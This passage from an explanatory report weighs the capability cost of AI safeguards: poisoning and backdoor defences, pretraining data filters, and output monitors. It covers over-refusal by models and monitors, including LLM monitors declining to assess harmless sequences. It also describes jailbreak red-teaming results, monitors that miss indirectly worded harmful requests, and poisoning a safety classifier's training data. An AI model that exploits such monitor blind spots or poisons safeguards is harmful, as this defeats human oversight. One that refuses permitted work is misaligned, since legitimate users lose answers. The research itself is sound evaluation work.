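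The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. In the tests that trained a classifier from scratch, accuracy was about 95% with no defence and about 90% with SAGE. But in one of these tests, accuracy was also five points lower with a rival filter that discarded only about 205 of the 50,000 images. Removing 0.4% of the images can hardly lower accuracy by five points, so most of the drop probably comes from another difference between the defended and undefended training runs. Training runs with exactly the poisoned images removed, or with images removed at random, would have settled the question, but the study included neither.

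Comparisons among the defended models are more reliable. In one test, SAGE and a rival called EPIC both cut the attack's success rate to 5%. SAGE removed about 900 images and EPIC about 20,200, or 40% of the dataset, but EPIC's model was only 1.9 points less accurate than SAGE's. The number of examples a filter discards is therefore a poor measure of the capability lost.

Recall can also be a misleading measure of a filter's protection, because attacks vary widely in how much poison they need. On a second image collection, SAGE caught only half the poison but cut the attack's successes from six in 20 trials to two. The ToxicTextCLIP attack, by contrast, still worked after nine-tenths of its poison was removed.

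SAGE was less effective against backdoors, leaving four of them with success rates between 13% and 46%. A rival defence, FLARE, kept all four success rates to about 10% or less, but its models were only 46% to 55% accurate, compared with 93% to 95% for SAGE. Activation clustering, a cleaning method from 2018 that splits each class into two groups and discards the smaller, barely affected three of the four.

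The choice of verified examples mattered more than their number. SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 images in this comparison when Han and colleagues took the clean examples evenly from all ten classes, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when they drew them at random. A random draw can miss a class, which leaves SAGE without verified evidence that the honest images in that class are clean. A developer with a limited inspection budget can therefore keep much more honest data by spreading the checks across every kind of contribution.

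All such methods depend on their supposedly clean examples being clean. Han and colleagues cite *Meta-Sift*, a 2023 study in which five defences failed when less than 1% of their reference set was poisoned. One of them did worse than random selection with a single poisoned image among 100. Professional inspectors in the same study missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that kept their correct labels.

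Together these findings cast doubt on large reference sets. Suppose 1% of a dataset is poisoned and inspectors miss 86% of the poison. A reference set of 1,000 images that passed inspection would then contain about nine poisoned ones, or nearly 1%. A set of 20 would have about a one-in-six chance of containing any. The smaller set is easier to check thoroughly, but a mistake in it could do more harm, because each class has only two examples. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE with a contaminated set.

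### Knowing the attack is not the same as knowing the labels

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that defenders who knew exactly what to look for still could not remove some poison. Most of the defences reduced the attack's success little more than deleting 10% of the examples at random did, which the team tested as a control.

A defender who knows everything about the attack still has to judge each example by its content, without the correct label that a perfect detector has. The study's main datasets were entirely poisoned, so a perfect detector would have deleted everything, but the fully informed defenders kept most of the examples. If the content doesn't reveal which examples are poisoned, judging it better won't help, but reliable records of where each example came from might.

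## Experiments on filtering pretraining data

Most pretraining filters remove text that is largely accurate and that no attacker planted. Developers remove it because of what a model could learn from it. The safety tax depends on how much else the model fails to learn as a result.

To measure a filter's capability cost, researchers train matched models, one on the full corpus and the others on filtered versions of it. They test every model on the forbidden subject, where the filtered models should score low, and on general ability, where they should match the unfiltered model. They also test closely related subjects that the models are supposed to keep, because a filter for dangerous virology will probably remove some ordinary biology, though it is unlikely to remove much about contract law.

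Even a perfect topic filter makes a model less capable, because its rule also excludes useful material. A model can learn about cell membranes, statistics and scientific English from a paper on how a virus enters cells, but a perfect virology filter removes the whole paper. Vaccine developers lose more than other users because they need the model to know virology.

### Effects on general ability

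O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). The last 50 billion formed a separate stage with more scientific papers and worked questions. The filtered models were trained on a little of their text more than once to reach the same total.

The team tested for forbidden knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology. They dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. In a harder version, they never showed the model the options together, and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. Guessing scores about 25% on either version. The team measured general ability with four tests, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The table gives scores in percent, with one trained model per row.

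| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Term list | Term list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Term list | List, then classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| List, then classifier | List, then classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
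| List, then classifier | Term list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

Every filter lowered the hidden-options score to about chance. The general average fell by half a point with the term list alone but rose by almost two points when a classifier rechecked the list's choices in the final stage.

That rise is weak evidence that filtering helps. Nearly all of it comes from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. In another comparison in the paper, the unfiltered model scored 51.9% on LAMBADA, so most of the gain may be noise. The team had also replaced the discarded documents with ones that the term list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so this filtered model trained on more science text than it would have if the documents had simply been deleted.

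Filtering with the term list alone lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. Adding the classifier in the final stage reduced the loss to 0.1 points, even though the two models knew about equally little of the forbidden subject. Taken at face value, better detection recovered 1.6 points, so the term list's detection errors accounted for at least that much of the loss. But the unfiltered model's MMLU score differs by 0.8 points between two of the paper's comparisons, so the true figure could be much smaller.

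Using both stages throughout took 0.83% as much computing as training, and about half of that went on generating synthetic text rather than checking documents.

### Losses in neighbouring subjects

An average score across many subjects can hide a loss in one of them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the related subject to preserve. They could only train models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which contain too little knowledge about weapons for a test to detect a change. Their definition of medicine included virology, immunology and medical genetics, so the filter had to separate medical texts from very similar biology texts.

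Rathi and Radford mainly compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens. One page in their data describes an indoor vegetable farm and mentions in passing that its clean conditions keep out *E. coli* and salmonella. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole page, but a token filter can target just the few medical words. They tried two ways of filtering tokens. With loss masking, the model still gets the medical words as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those words with a placeholder, so the model doesn't get them as context either.

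The experiments used models with 521 million parameters and removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At equal effective recall (the same loss on medical text), the token-filtered model had the lower loss on biology text.

This is probably because a document filter also removes the harmless sentences in a medical document. A perfect document classifier would do the same, so the rule cost depends partly on how large a piece of text the rule applies to. A better token classifier does not explain the result, since the document classifier had the higher F1 (a score that combines precision and recall), at 0.94 compared with 0.89, though the two were measured on different labels.

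The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered exam scores in biology and had no effect in other subjects.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found greater damage to biology. They also tried to remove medical knowledge while sparing biology, using a document filter that removed 20% of the corpus. In two sets of runs with their smallest models, filtering raised the loss on biology abstracts 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as the loss on medical text. The loss on the general text that survived the filter did not rise. The exam results were better, with performance on medicine falling roughly three to four times as much as performance on biology.

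Their figures suggest that more than half of the 20% of the corpus that the filter removed wasn't medical. At a stricter threshold, the same classifier selected 5% of the corpus with a precision of 94% and a recall of 51%, which implies that about 9% of the corpus was medical. This estimate is rough, because precision and recall were measured on documents, while the 5% and 20% are shares of tokens.

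Token filtering was no more selective than document filtering on Glarou and Jaggi's exam questions, because it reduced performance in both medicine and biology about twice as much. The experiment did not match the two filters on medical loss, so this result doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, but deleting tokens may have a smaller advantage on exam questions than on plain text.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

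Rathi and Radford's best-known result is that token removal slowed the learning of medicine more than 7,000-fold in their largest model, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Both figures come from the equivalent-compute conversion, which divides the filtered model's training compute by the compute at which the line for unfiltered models reaches the same loss on medical text.

Suppose each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of compute. Training the 1.8-billion-parameter model then took about $4 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. With document filtering, it had as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters. With token removal, it had as much as an unfiltered model with about 22 million.

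The smallest unfiltered model in the series had 61 million parameters. The 30-fold figure therefore falls within the range Rathi and Radford measured, but the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extrapolating below that range and is much less certain. Token removal was still clearly the stronger filter.

With the exponent of 0.05 from an earlier example, a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a 19% higher loss and a 7,000-fold slowdown to a 56% higher loss. The safety tax is calculated the same way on biology text, where the ratio should stay close to 1.

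Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. With more compute, filtered models improved at medicine more slowly than unfiltered ones.

### How labelling errors change the result

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of a worse classifier by randomly flipping some of their classifier's decisions and training new models on the resulting data. A small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective when the rate was low, but mattered less when it was already high. Their best classifier was imperfect, so a perfect one might suppress medical capability considerably better. Random flips only roughly imitate real mistakes, which tend to fall on borderline text.

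A low threshold can make up for a poor classifier if the model is large enough, because aggressive filtering removes nearly all of the medical text but leaves some text on everything else. At any size, though, Rathi and Radford's models were worse in all areas when trained on heavily filtered text.

Classifiers can label tokens well without expensive training labels. Those trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens than those trained on token labels. Token classifiers trained on a weaker model's flawed labels were also more accurate than those labels, while document classifiers were not.

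Classifier errors do more damage when developers train the model against the removed text as well as deleting it. In Glarou and Jaggi's method, suppression, every 50 training steps are followed by one step in the opposite direction, which makes the model worse at predicting a set of medical documents. The model still learns medicine from any medical document the classifier misses. If the classifier wrongly puts a harmless document in the suppression set, the model loses that document and also trains against it.

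Glarou and Jaggi built the suppression set from the 5% of the corpus that their classifier rated most medical. About one document in 17 in that set was a false positive. At about one billion parameters, the loss on biology exam answers rose by 0.59 with suppression and by 0.44 with document filtering alone. They did not vary the quality of the classifier, so they can't say how much of that difference came from its errors.

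A pretraining filter can also make the trained model refuse requests it should answer. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained on document-filtered text refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in other refusals. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-removal model had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

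### What filters have removed from real corpora

Researchers can also study false positives by reading what a filter removed. In the best-known early audit, Jesse Dodge and colleagues in 2021 examined C4, a 2019 collection of web text that excluded every page containing a word from a list of obscene terms. They found that the list disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups. Rathi and Radford cite the audit to illustrate a more general problem, that unwanted words often occur in otherwise harmless documents, so deleting whole documents removes too much good text. O'Brien and colleagues cite it, along with Stranisci and Hardmeier's 2025 survey of harm filters, as evidence of cultural bias in filtering.

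O'Brien and colleagues also looked at a small random sample of what their own filter had removed from the final training stage. Most of the removed documents were scientific papers, often on public health or virology. The sample also included these:

- a news report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant
- an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19
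- a programmer's question about how to protect software from copying
- a set of French translation exercises, one of which mentioned drought monitoring

The classifier had checked all four and agreed with the term list. The team had trained it only on English text, which may explain why it flagged the translation exercises, and had set its threshold very low. They concluded that their filters probably have high false positive rates. But two documents per source are far too few to estimate those rates, and the team did not measure them on the corpus because labelling enough of it would have taken a lot of work.

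The sample helps explain why general scores barely moved. Deleting a document about a basketball tournament has almost no effect on a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. False positives in immunology would matter more, because the corpus contains less immunology and the filter removes more of it.

### Which studies had perfect labels

None of these text experiments included a run with perfect labels. O'Brien and colleagues' term list and classifier made an unknown number of errors on the real corpus, and Rathi and Radford's token labels were noisy. Glarou and Jaggi took their labels from a language model, which had an F1 of 0.89 on 300 documents they had labelled by hand.

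The experiment closest to filtering with perfect labels comes from biology. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict hidden parts of proteins' amino acid sequences, much as language models predict words. They removed viral proteins from the training data without a classifier, using a public database that records which organism each protein comes from. The records may contain mistakes, but they don't depend on whether a protein looks viral.

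With these labels, filtering had almost no effect on how well the models predicted non-viral proteins. The loss on these proteins changed by at most 0.008 at every model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The widest filter also removed non-viral proteins that closely resembled viral ones, as an overcautious classifier would, but the effect on predictions for the remaining proteins was still too small to matter.

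Legitimate users of viral data lost much more. In one test, a model predicts how a mutation changes a protein, which could help a vaccine designer. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained on filtered data improved only 36% as much on viral proteins as those trained on unfiltered data, with a wide margin of error (13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, they improved 99% as much. If the database labels are right, all of the viral loss is rule cost.

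A narrower rule would have preserved more capability. For models with 650 million parameters, excluding only proteins from viruses that infect humans removed 0.11% of the data and raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. The widest filter removed about 42 times as much data (4.8%) but raised the loss only 1.6 times as much (0.161).

These results may not carry over to text, because a protein comes from one organism, whereas a document can cover both medicine and biology. The team also trained each model only once. They did not train a model on data sorted by an imperfect classifier, so the study measures the rule cost but not the detector cost.

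The text experiments don't separate the loss caused by classifier errors from the loss caused by removing the targeted material, because they don't include a model trained on correctly filtered text. Glarou and Jaggi's filter clearly harmed performance in biology, but removing only the medical text, about 9% of the corpus, might have done far less harm or nearly as much. A smaller loss would be a reason to build a better classifier, while a similar loss would mean that only a narrower rule would help. A team could find out by building a small corpus from journals whose subjects it already knows, then training one model on the correctly sorted text and another on the text as a classifier sorts it.

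### When computing is plentiful and text is scarce

The value of wrongly deleted text also depends on how much other text the developer has. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied quality filters, which developers use to remove spam, repetition and badly written pages so that a model learns faster. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They applied five standard filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the sample, and trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times.

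With little computing power, models did better when trained on the filtered versions of the data. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filtered versions. The larger models even benefited from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order, presumably because a shuffled page still shows which things are related.

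Mohri and colleagues used further runs with up to 10 billion tokens to make an estimate for an archive of 240 trillion tokens. They estimated that models trained on the unfiltered archive would start to outperform models trained on the output of one common filter at about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. They expect filtering to remain important while computing power is limited.

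For safety filters, this means that harmless text has some value even when it looks like junk, and that its value grows once a developer has the computing power to train on more fresh text than it can find. It also means that Rathi and Radford's finding that large models can make up for aggressive filtering depends on having other text to train on. Their largest model needed only about 36 billion tokens, so plenty was available. A developer that had already trained on all the available text several times could not so easily replace what its filter removed.

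This result doesn't count against safety filtering, because a safety filter is supposed to make the model worse at one subject, whereas a quality filter has failed if the model does worse without the deleted text. Mohri and colleagues measured general prediction loss and a few common benchmarks, not dangerous knowledge. If large models can learn from shuffled pages, they may also learn more from the dangerous documents that a safety filter misses. The experiments also don't show how much capability a model loses to safety filtering, because even the mildest of the five filters removed about half of the text, while O'Brien and colleagues' term list removed about a twelfth of the documents.

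Mohri and colleagues accept that some text is harmful to learn from, such as pages that state falsehoods in the same style as reliable ones. They had a language model compare web pages with exam questions in four subjects. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least twelve to one.

### Restoring knowledge for the people who need it

The rule cost matters less if honest users can get the missing knowledge back, but attackers can often use the same methods. Fine-tuning is the obvious method. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on weapons-related papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would cost only about $50 in computing. The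 papers are harder to get, since the collection O'Brien and colleagues used was part of a project that cost more than $200,000.

Where the data are public, filtering gives little protection. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest protein model's performance on viral proteins for less than $80. A vaccine laboratory could do the same, so the rule cost is low for users with some technical skill, but so is the barrier to misuse. Suppression makes recovering the capability harder for both legitimate users and those who would misuse it. After suppression, Glarou and Jaggi's largest model needed about 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone, but still only 2.09 million tokens.

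Users can also supply the knowledge in the prompt. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues answered questions about weapons-related biology well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. This is a weakness in a model that anyone can download, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company running its own model could benefit from it by connecting the model to a database of dual-use papers only for users it trusts.

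Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the forbidden text in the training data. In ordinary training, every passage can adjust all of the model's parameters. With gradient routing, passages labelled as forbidden adjust only a set of parameters reserved for them. The developer can remove those parameters before releasing the model, which should also remove most of the forbidden knowledge.

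Gradient routing may tolerate labelling errors better than filtering does. If a filter misses a document, the whole model trains on it. With gradient routing, the reserved parameters already hold related knowledge, so in principle the model can learn to use them for unlabelled passages on the same subject. Glarou and Jaggi cite a 2025 version of the method, *Beyond Data Filtering*, which resisted fine-tuning and could outperform filtering when the labels were imperfect. They did not compare it with their own method.

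Maiwald and colleagues note that a single training run of this kind can produce two models. The developer can keep the full version for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, and offer the reduced version to everyone else. Trusted users then lose no capability to the rule or to false positives. Other users still lose the forbidden subject, along with any harmless knowledge that ended up in the reserved parameters because of labeling errors.

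## Tests of output monitors before and outside deployment

Testing a monitor on a finished model takes much less compute than testing a pretraining filter, because developers can run many versions of the monitor on the same prompts and answers without training a new model. Developers have published precise error rates for some monitors, but those rates depend heavily on which prompts they used.

### What developers test monitors on

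The simplest test uses prompts that people or language models have labelled harmful or harmless. Testers measure the monitor's recall on the harmful prompts and its false positive rate on the harmless ones. Most harmless prompts, such as a request for a holiday itinerary, are easy to classify because they look nothing like harmful ones.

Over-refusal benchmarks, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, are collections of harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest has 250 prompts that contain a word associated with harm, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. These benchmarks can show whether a monitor reacts to vocabulary rather than meaning, but not how often it wrongly blocks answers to ordinary users, because the prompts were chosen to be difficult.

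Developers can also run a monitor silently, recording its verdicts on real traffic without blocking any answers. This tests the monitor on the true mix of requests. But the traffic has no labels to check the verdicts against, and because users never see the verdicts, a silent run doesn't show how honest users would rephrase a blocked question or how attackers would adapt.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

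*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors trained on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what is allowed and forbidden. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads the answer as the monitored model writes it and can stop it partway.

The team paid outsiders to attack a prototype. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

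A later version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic.

The 3,000 hours of attacks were therefore made on a different system from the one on which the 0.38 points were measured. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader set of weapons that the prototype had covered, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 0.38 points also represent only about 19 extra refusals, so given sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

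*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a rebuilt version of the old design with three new ones. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the question, which makes coded language easier to recognise. The two-stage system checks every exchange with a classifier that needs little compute and sends only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. The final system replaces the first-stage classifier with a probe, a tiny classifier that reads the numbers the model computes internally. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got usable answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

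| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious failures per 100,000 attack attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The 0.050% comes from a silent run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. Anthropic calls it an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38%. But the rebuilt old design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop did not come from the new architecture. Newer classifiers, different thresholds and different traffic could have contributed. The 0.38% and 0.050% figures also measure different things, since the first is the increase in all refusals and the second is the share of queries that the monitor flagged.

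The paper also did not establish that the refused queries were harmless. The monitor refused 0.050% of all queries, and some of those may have been real attempts to get help with weapons. The figure is therefore an upper limit on wrongful refusals, equal to at most 500 in a million queries.

The exchange classifier reduced both refusals and serious failures, which changing the threshold can't do. It had more information, but it also used a larger model to check answers than the old design, so the improvement could come from the extra information, the larger model or both. The final system's lead in robustness is less certain, because it had one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts and the two-stage system's rate would give about 1.7.

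### Why a false positive rate does not carry over

A monitor's overall false positive rate is an average over different kinds of harmless request:

$$f = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of harmless requests that are of kind $k$, and $f_k$ is the monitor's false positive rate on that kind. A new source of prompts changes the weights and may also contain kinds of request the developer never tested.

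Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The team also tested the classifiers on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The model itself refused 3.6% of these, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

These rates are all compatible with the 0.38-point average. If the classifiers blocked real questions as hard as GPQA's at the same rate, such questions could make up as much as 1.5% of Claude.ai traffic without pushing the average above 0.38 points. The chemists asking them would lose a quarter of their answers. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so a perfect detector would have avoided at least part of that loss.

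A low false-positive rate on a benchmark may also result from how the developer set the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues chose theirs so that the system added no more than 0.5 percentage points of false positives on longer WildChat conversations and no more than 5 on OR-Bench. A low rate on either dataset is therefore no evidence about other prompts. Cunningham and colleagues set both the rebuilt old design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, yet one refused almost twice as much production traffic as the other. A probe set to the same WildChat rate as their other classifiers also flagged more harmless science requests than those classifiers did.

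Google DeepMind found even larger differences between sources. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested monitors meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Unlike Anthropic's, these monitors read only the user's input. The table gives false positive rates, in percent, for four probes and one language model used as a monitor.

| Monitor | Short coding prompts | Very long coding prompts | Borderline prompts | Borderline conversations |
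|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| Probe selected for further tests | 0.7 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Linear probe, average score | 1.1 | 0.5 | 11.4 | 8.2 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 16.8 | 75.4 |
| Probe that adds up its highest scores | 1.1 | 82.1 | 6.0 | 9.8 |

The last three probes are almost equally accurate on short harmless prompts, but on very long ones their false positive rates range from 0.5% to 82.1%. The team had set the thresholds on short prompts only. The long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, which gives a probe that relies on high scores many more chances to produce one by accident. Averaging over the whole text avoids this problem, but the harmless code then dilutes the score of a short harmful request. The averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

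The rates for borderline conversations are less precise. They are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had only 61 conversations.

When choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave the false positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, the miss rate 5, and the false positive rate on borderline prompts 2. These weights are reasonable for a product whose users rarely send borderline prompts. But a security researcher may send little else, and the weights count that person's answers lost to false positives very little.

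### How checking in stages cuts the cost

Suppose a cheap first check costs $c_1$ per request, a better second check costs $c_2$, and the first check escalates a share $e$ of requests. The average cost per request is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In the two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The total was therefore about 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first classifier accounted for 77% of that total, so the obvious way to save more was to reduce the compute used by the first check. A probe uses almost no extra compute because the model has already done most of the computation. The final system's probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, which brought the total down to about 5.5% of that baseline, or roughly an eighth of the previous total.

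Staging also protects honest users from the first check's mistakes, because a flag there only sends the exchange to the second check. In the silent run, refusing every exchange that the probe escalated would have produced about 110 times as many refusals as the final system made. But the second check can't catch anything that the first one lets through, so the first check needs a low threshold for flagging.

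Google DeepMind's version also treats the probe's result as final when its score is very high, and uses a language model only for scores in between. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to select what a slower reasoning model should examine, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips that surveys monitoring practice. OpenAI sometimes runs the slower check in parallel so that users don't have to wait, but an answer may then reach the user before the check finishes.

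A developer can use these savings to run a better second check. Anthropic estimates that its final system would add about 1% to the computing cost of Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. That isn't directly comparable with the earlier 23.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the same monitor adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. Some monitoring is still more expensive. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI checks all of GPT-6 Astra's work with outside tools for signs of misalignment and describes the computing cost as significant.

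### What a monitor adds to the model's own refusals

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. If the model would have refused a request anyway, a monitor that flags it has prevented little. Karne therefore measured recall only on harmful requests that the model would answer:

$$\text{conditional recall} = \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmful, and the model would answer})$$

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, on indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests. Karne sampled eight responses to each version and counted a version as answered if at least one response complied. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

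Karne then set seven monitors to flag 1% of harmless WildChat prompts. The table gives their recall on the indirect versions. The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly, and the last column counts how many of these got past each monitor.

| Monitor | Recall if the model refuses | Recall if the model answers | Missed, out of 344 |
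|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Karne had two automated graders compare the answers with the original requests, and both found a harmful answer for 297 of the 344. This is evidence that the model was not answering only milder requests, which a monitor would be right to let through. In each of eight categories of harm, the four text-based monitors together also caught refused requests more often than answered ones. Karne attributes this to blunt wording, which the model and the monitors both treat as a sign of harm, so they tend to miss the same requests.

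The share of harmful requests a monitor flags is a poor measure of how many harmful answers it prevents. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt requests, or about 640. The model would have answered only 12 of the blunt requests, and Qwen3Guard caught nine of those. Its other flags can still be useful, because an attacker can keep trying until the model gives in, and repeated flags may help a developer identify the account.

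The same reasoning applies to the safety tax. For a monitor $M$ added to a particular model,

$$\text{benefit} = \Pr(M \text{ flags and the model would answer} \mid \text{harmful})$$
$$\text{cost} = \Pr(M \text{ flags and the model would answer} \mid \text{harmless})$$

In the WildChat chemistry test, the model and the classifiers together refused 7% of conversations, but the classifiers added only the 3.4% that the model would otherwise have answered.

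The harm a monitor prevents and the useful answers it blocks both change when the developer replaces the model, even if the monitor stays the same. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. A monitor with unchanged error rates may therefore prevent less harm on the newer model and block more useful answers. For example, if a monitor flags 2% of a group's harmless questions and the old model would have refused half of those anyway, the monitor blocks useful answers to 1% of the group's harmless questions. If the new model would answer all of the flagged questions, that share rises to 2%.

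In Karne's tests, the text-based monitors still missed more than a third of the 344 requests even when they flagged 10% of harmless prompts. Combining monitors helped little. The best pair missed 108 requests instead of 153, but it flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. Cunningham and colleagues had more success combining a probe with a classifier, perhaps because they trained both for the same narrow set of weapons questions. They chose the weights that did best on the test data, which inflates the result, although equal weights did almost as well.

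Retraining helped much more, but it changed which harmless requests the monitor flagged. When Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, its recall on new indirect requests that the model would answer rose from 24% to 98%. It also flagged 16% of harmless indirect requests, up from 0.6%. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data reduced that to 1.1% but lowered recall to 89%. This version had fewer false positives on ordinary prompts than the original monitor, but its false positive rate on XSTest was 9.4%, compared with the original's 0.4%.

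When Karne added harmless examples from OR-Bench to training data that contained only the original wordings, the monitor's recall on the answered requests fell to about 4%, apparently because it learned that indirect wording is safe. An adversary can exploit a classifier's sensitivity to its training data to increase the tax. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that tampering with a small part of that data can make the classifier flag most harmless requests of a chosen kind.

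### How close benchmark labels come to a perfect detector

A perfect detector would flag nothing in a set of harmless prompts, so a monitor's false positive rate on such a set is exactly its distance from perfect. GPQA is close to such a set, because its chemistry questions are exam questions and there is little reason to forbid them under a rule against helping with chemical weapons. The 26% rate is therefore almost entirely error.

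Label mistakes matter more when the measured rate is very low. If one WildChat prompt in 1,000 actually asked for forbidden help, a monitor that flagged 0.1% of the collection might be making no mistakes. Labels are also less reliable where attack and defence look alike. Security experts labelled some of the prompts Kramár and colleagues used, but the team still suspects wrong labels account for some of the apparent errors.

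Labels also reflect the benchmark's rule, which may differ from the developer's. Karne's harmful requests include misinformation and sexual content as well as weapons. A perfect monitor for chemical weapons would let most of them through, and a benchmark with broader rules would count each one as a miss. For dual-use questions, the labeler has to assume something about the sender that the text doesn't reveal, so some of a monitor's apparent errors on them are information cost.

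When the monitor is itself a language model, it may refuse to do the checking, and how those refusals are scored can matter as much as the labels. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether models could tell toxin sequences from harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to assess 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences, and Claude Sonnet 5 declined 83% and 38%. Counting these refusals as detections instead of leaving them out changed the measured recall by a factor of about ten. If a product blocks whatever its monitor won't assess, the refusals on harmless sequences are false positives and count toward the filter's capability cost.

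Real traffic represents ordinary use, unlike exam questions, but it lacks their reliable labels. A developer could fill much of this gap by running the monitor without blocking anything and having experts review what it flags. At the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, a million queries would produce about 500 flags, few enough for experts to read every one. Their reviews would show how many flags were false positives, apart from the experts' own mistakes. The developer could then put the same 500 queries to the unguarded model to see how many of the wrongly flagged ones it would have answered.

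## The cost users met when Claude Fable 5 was launched

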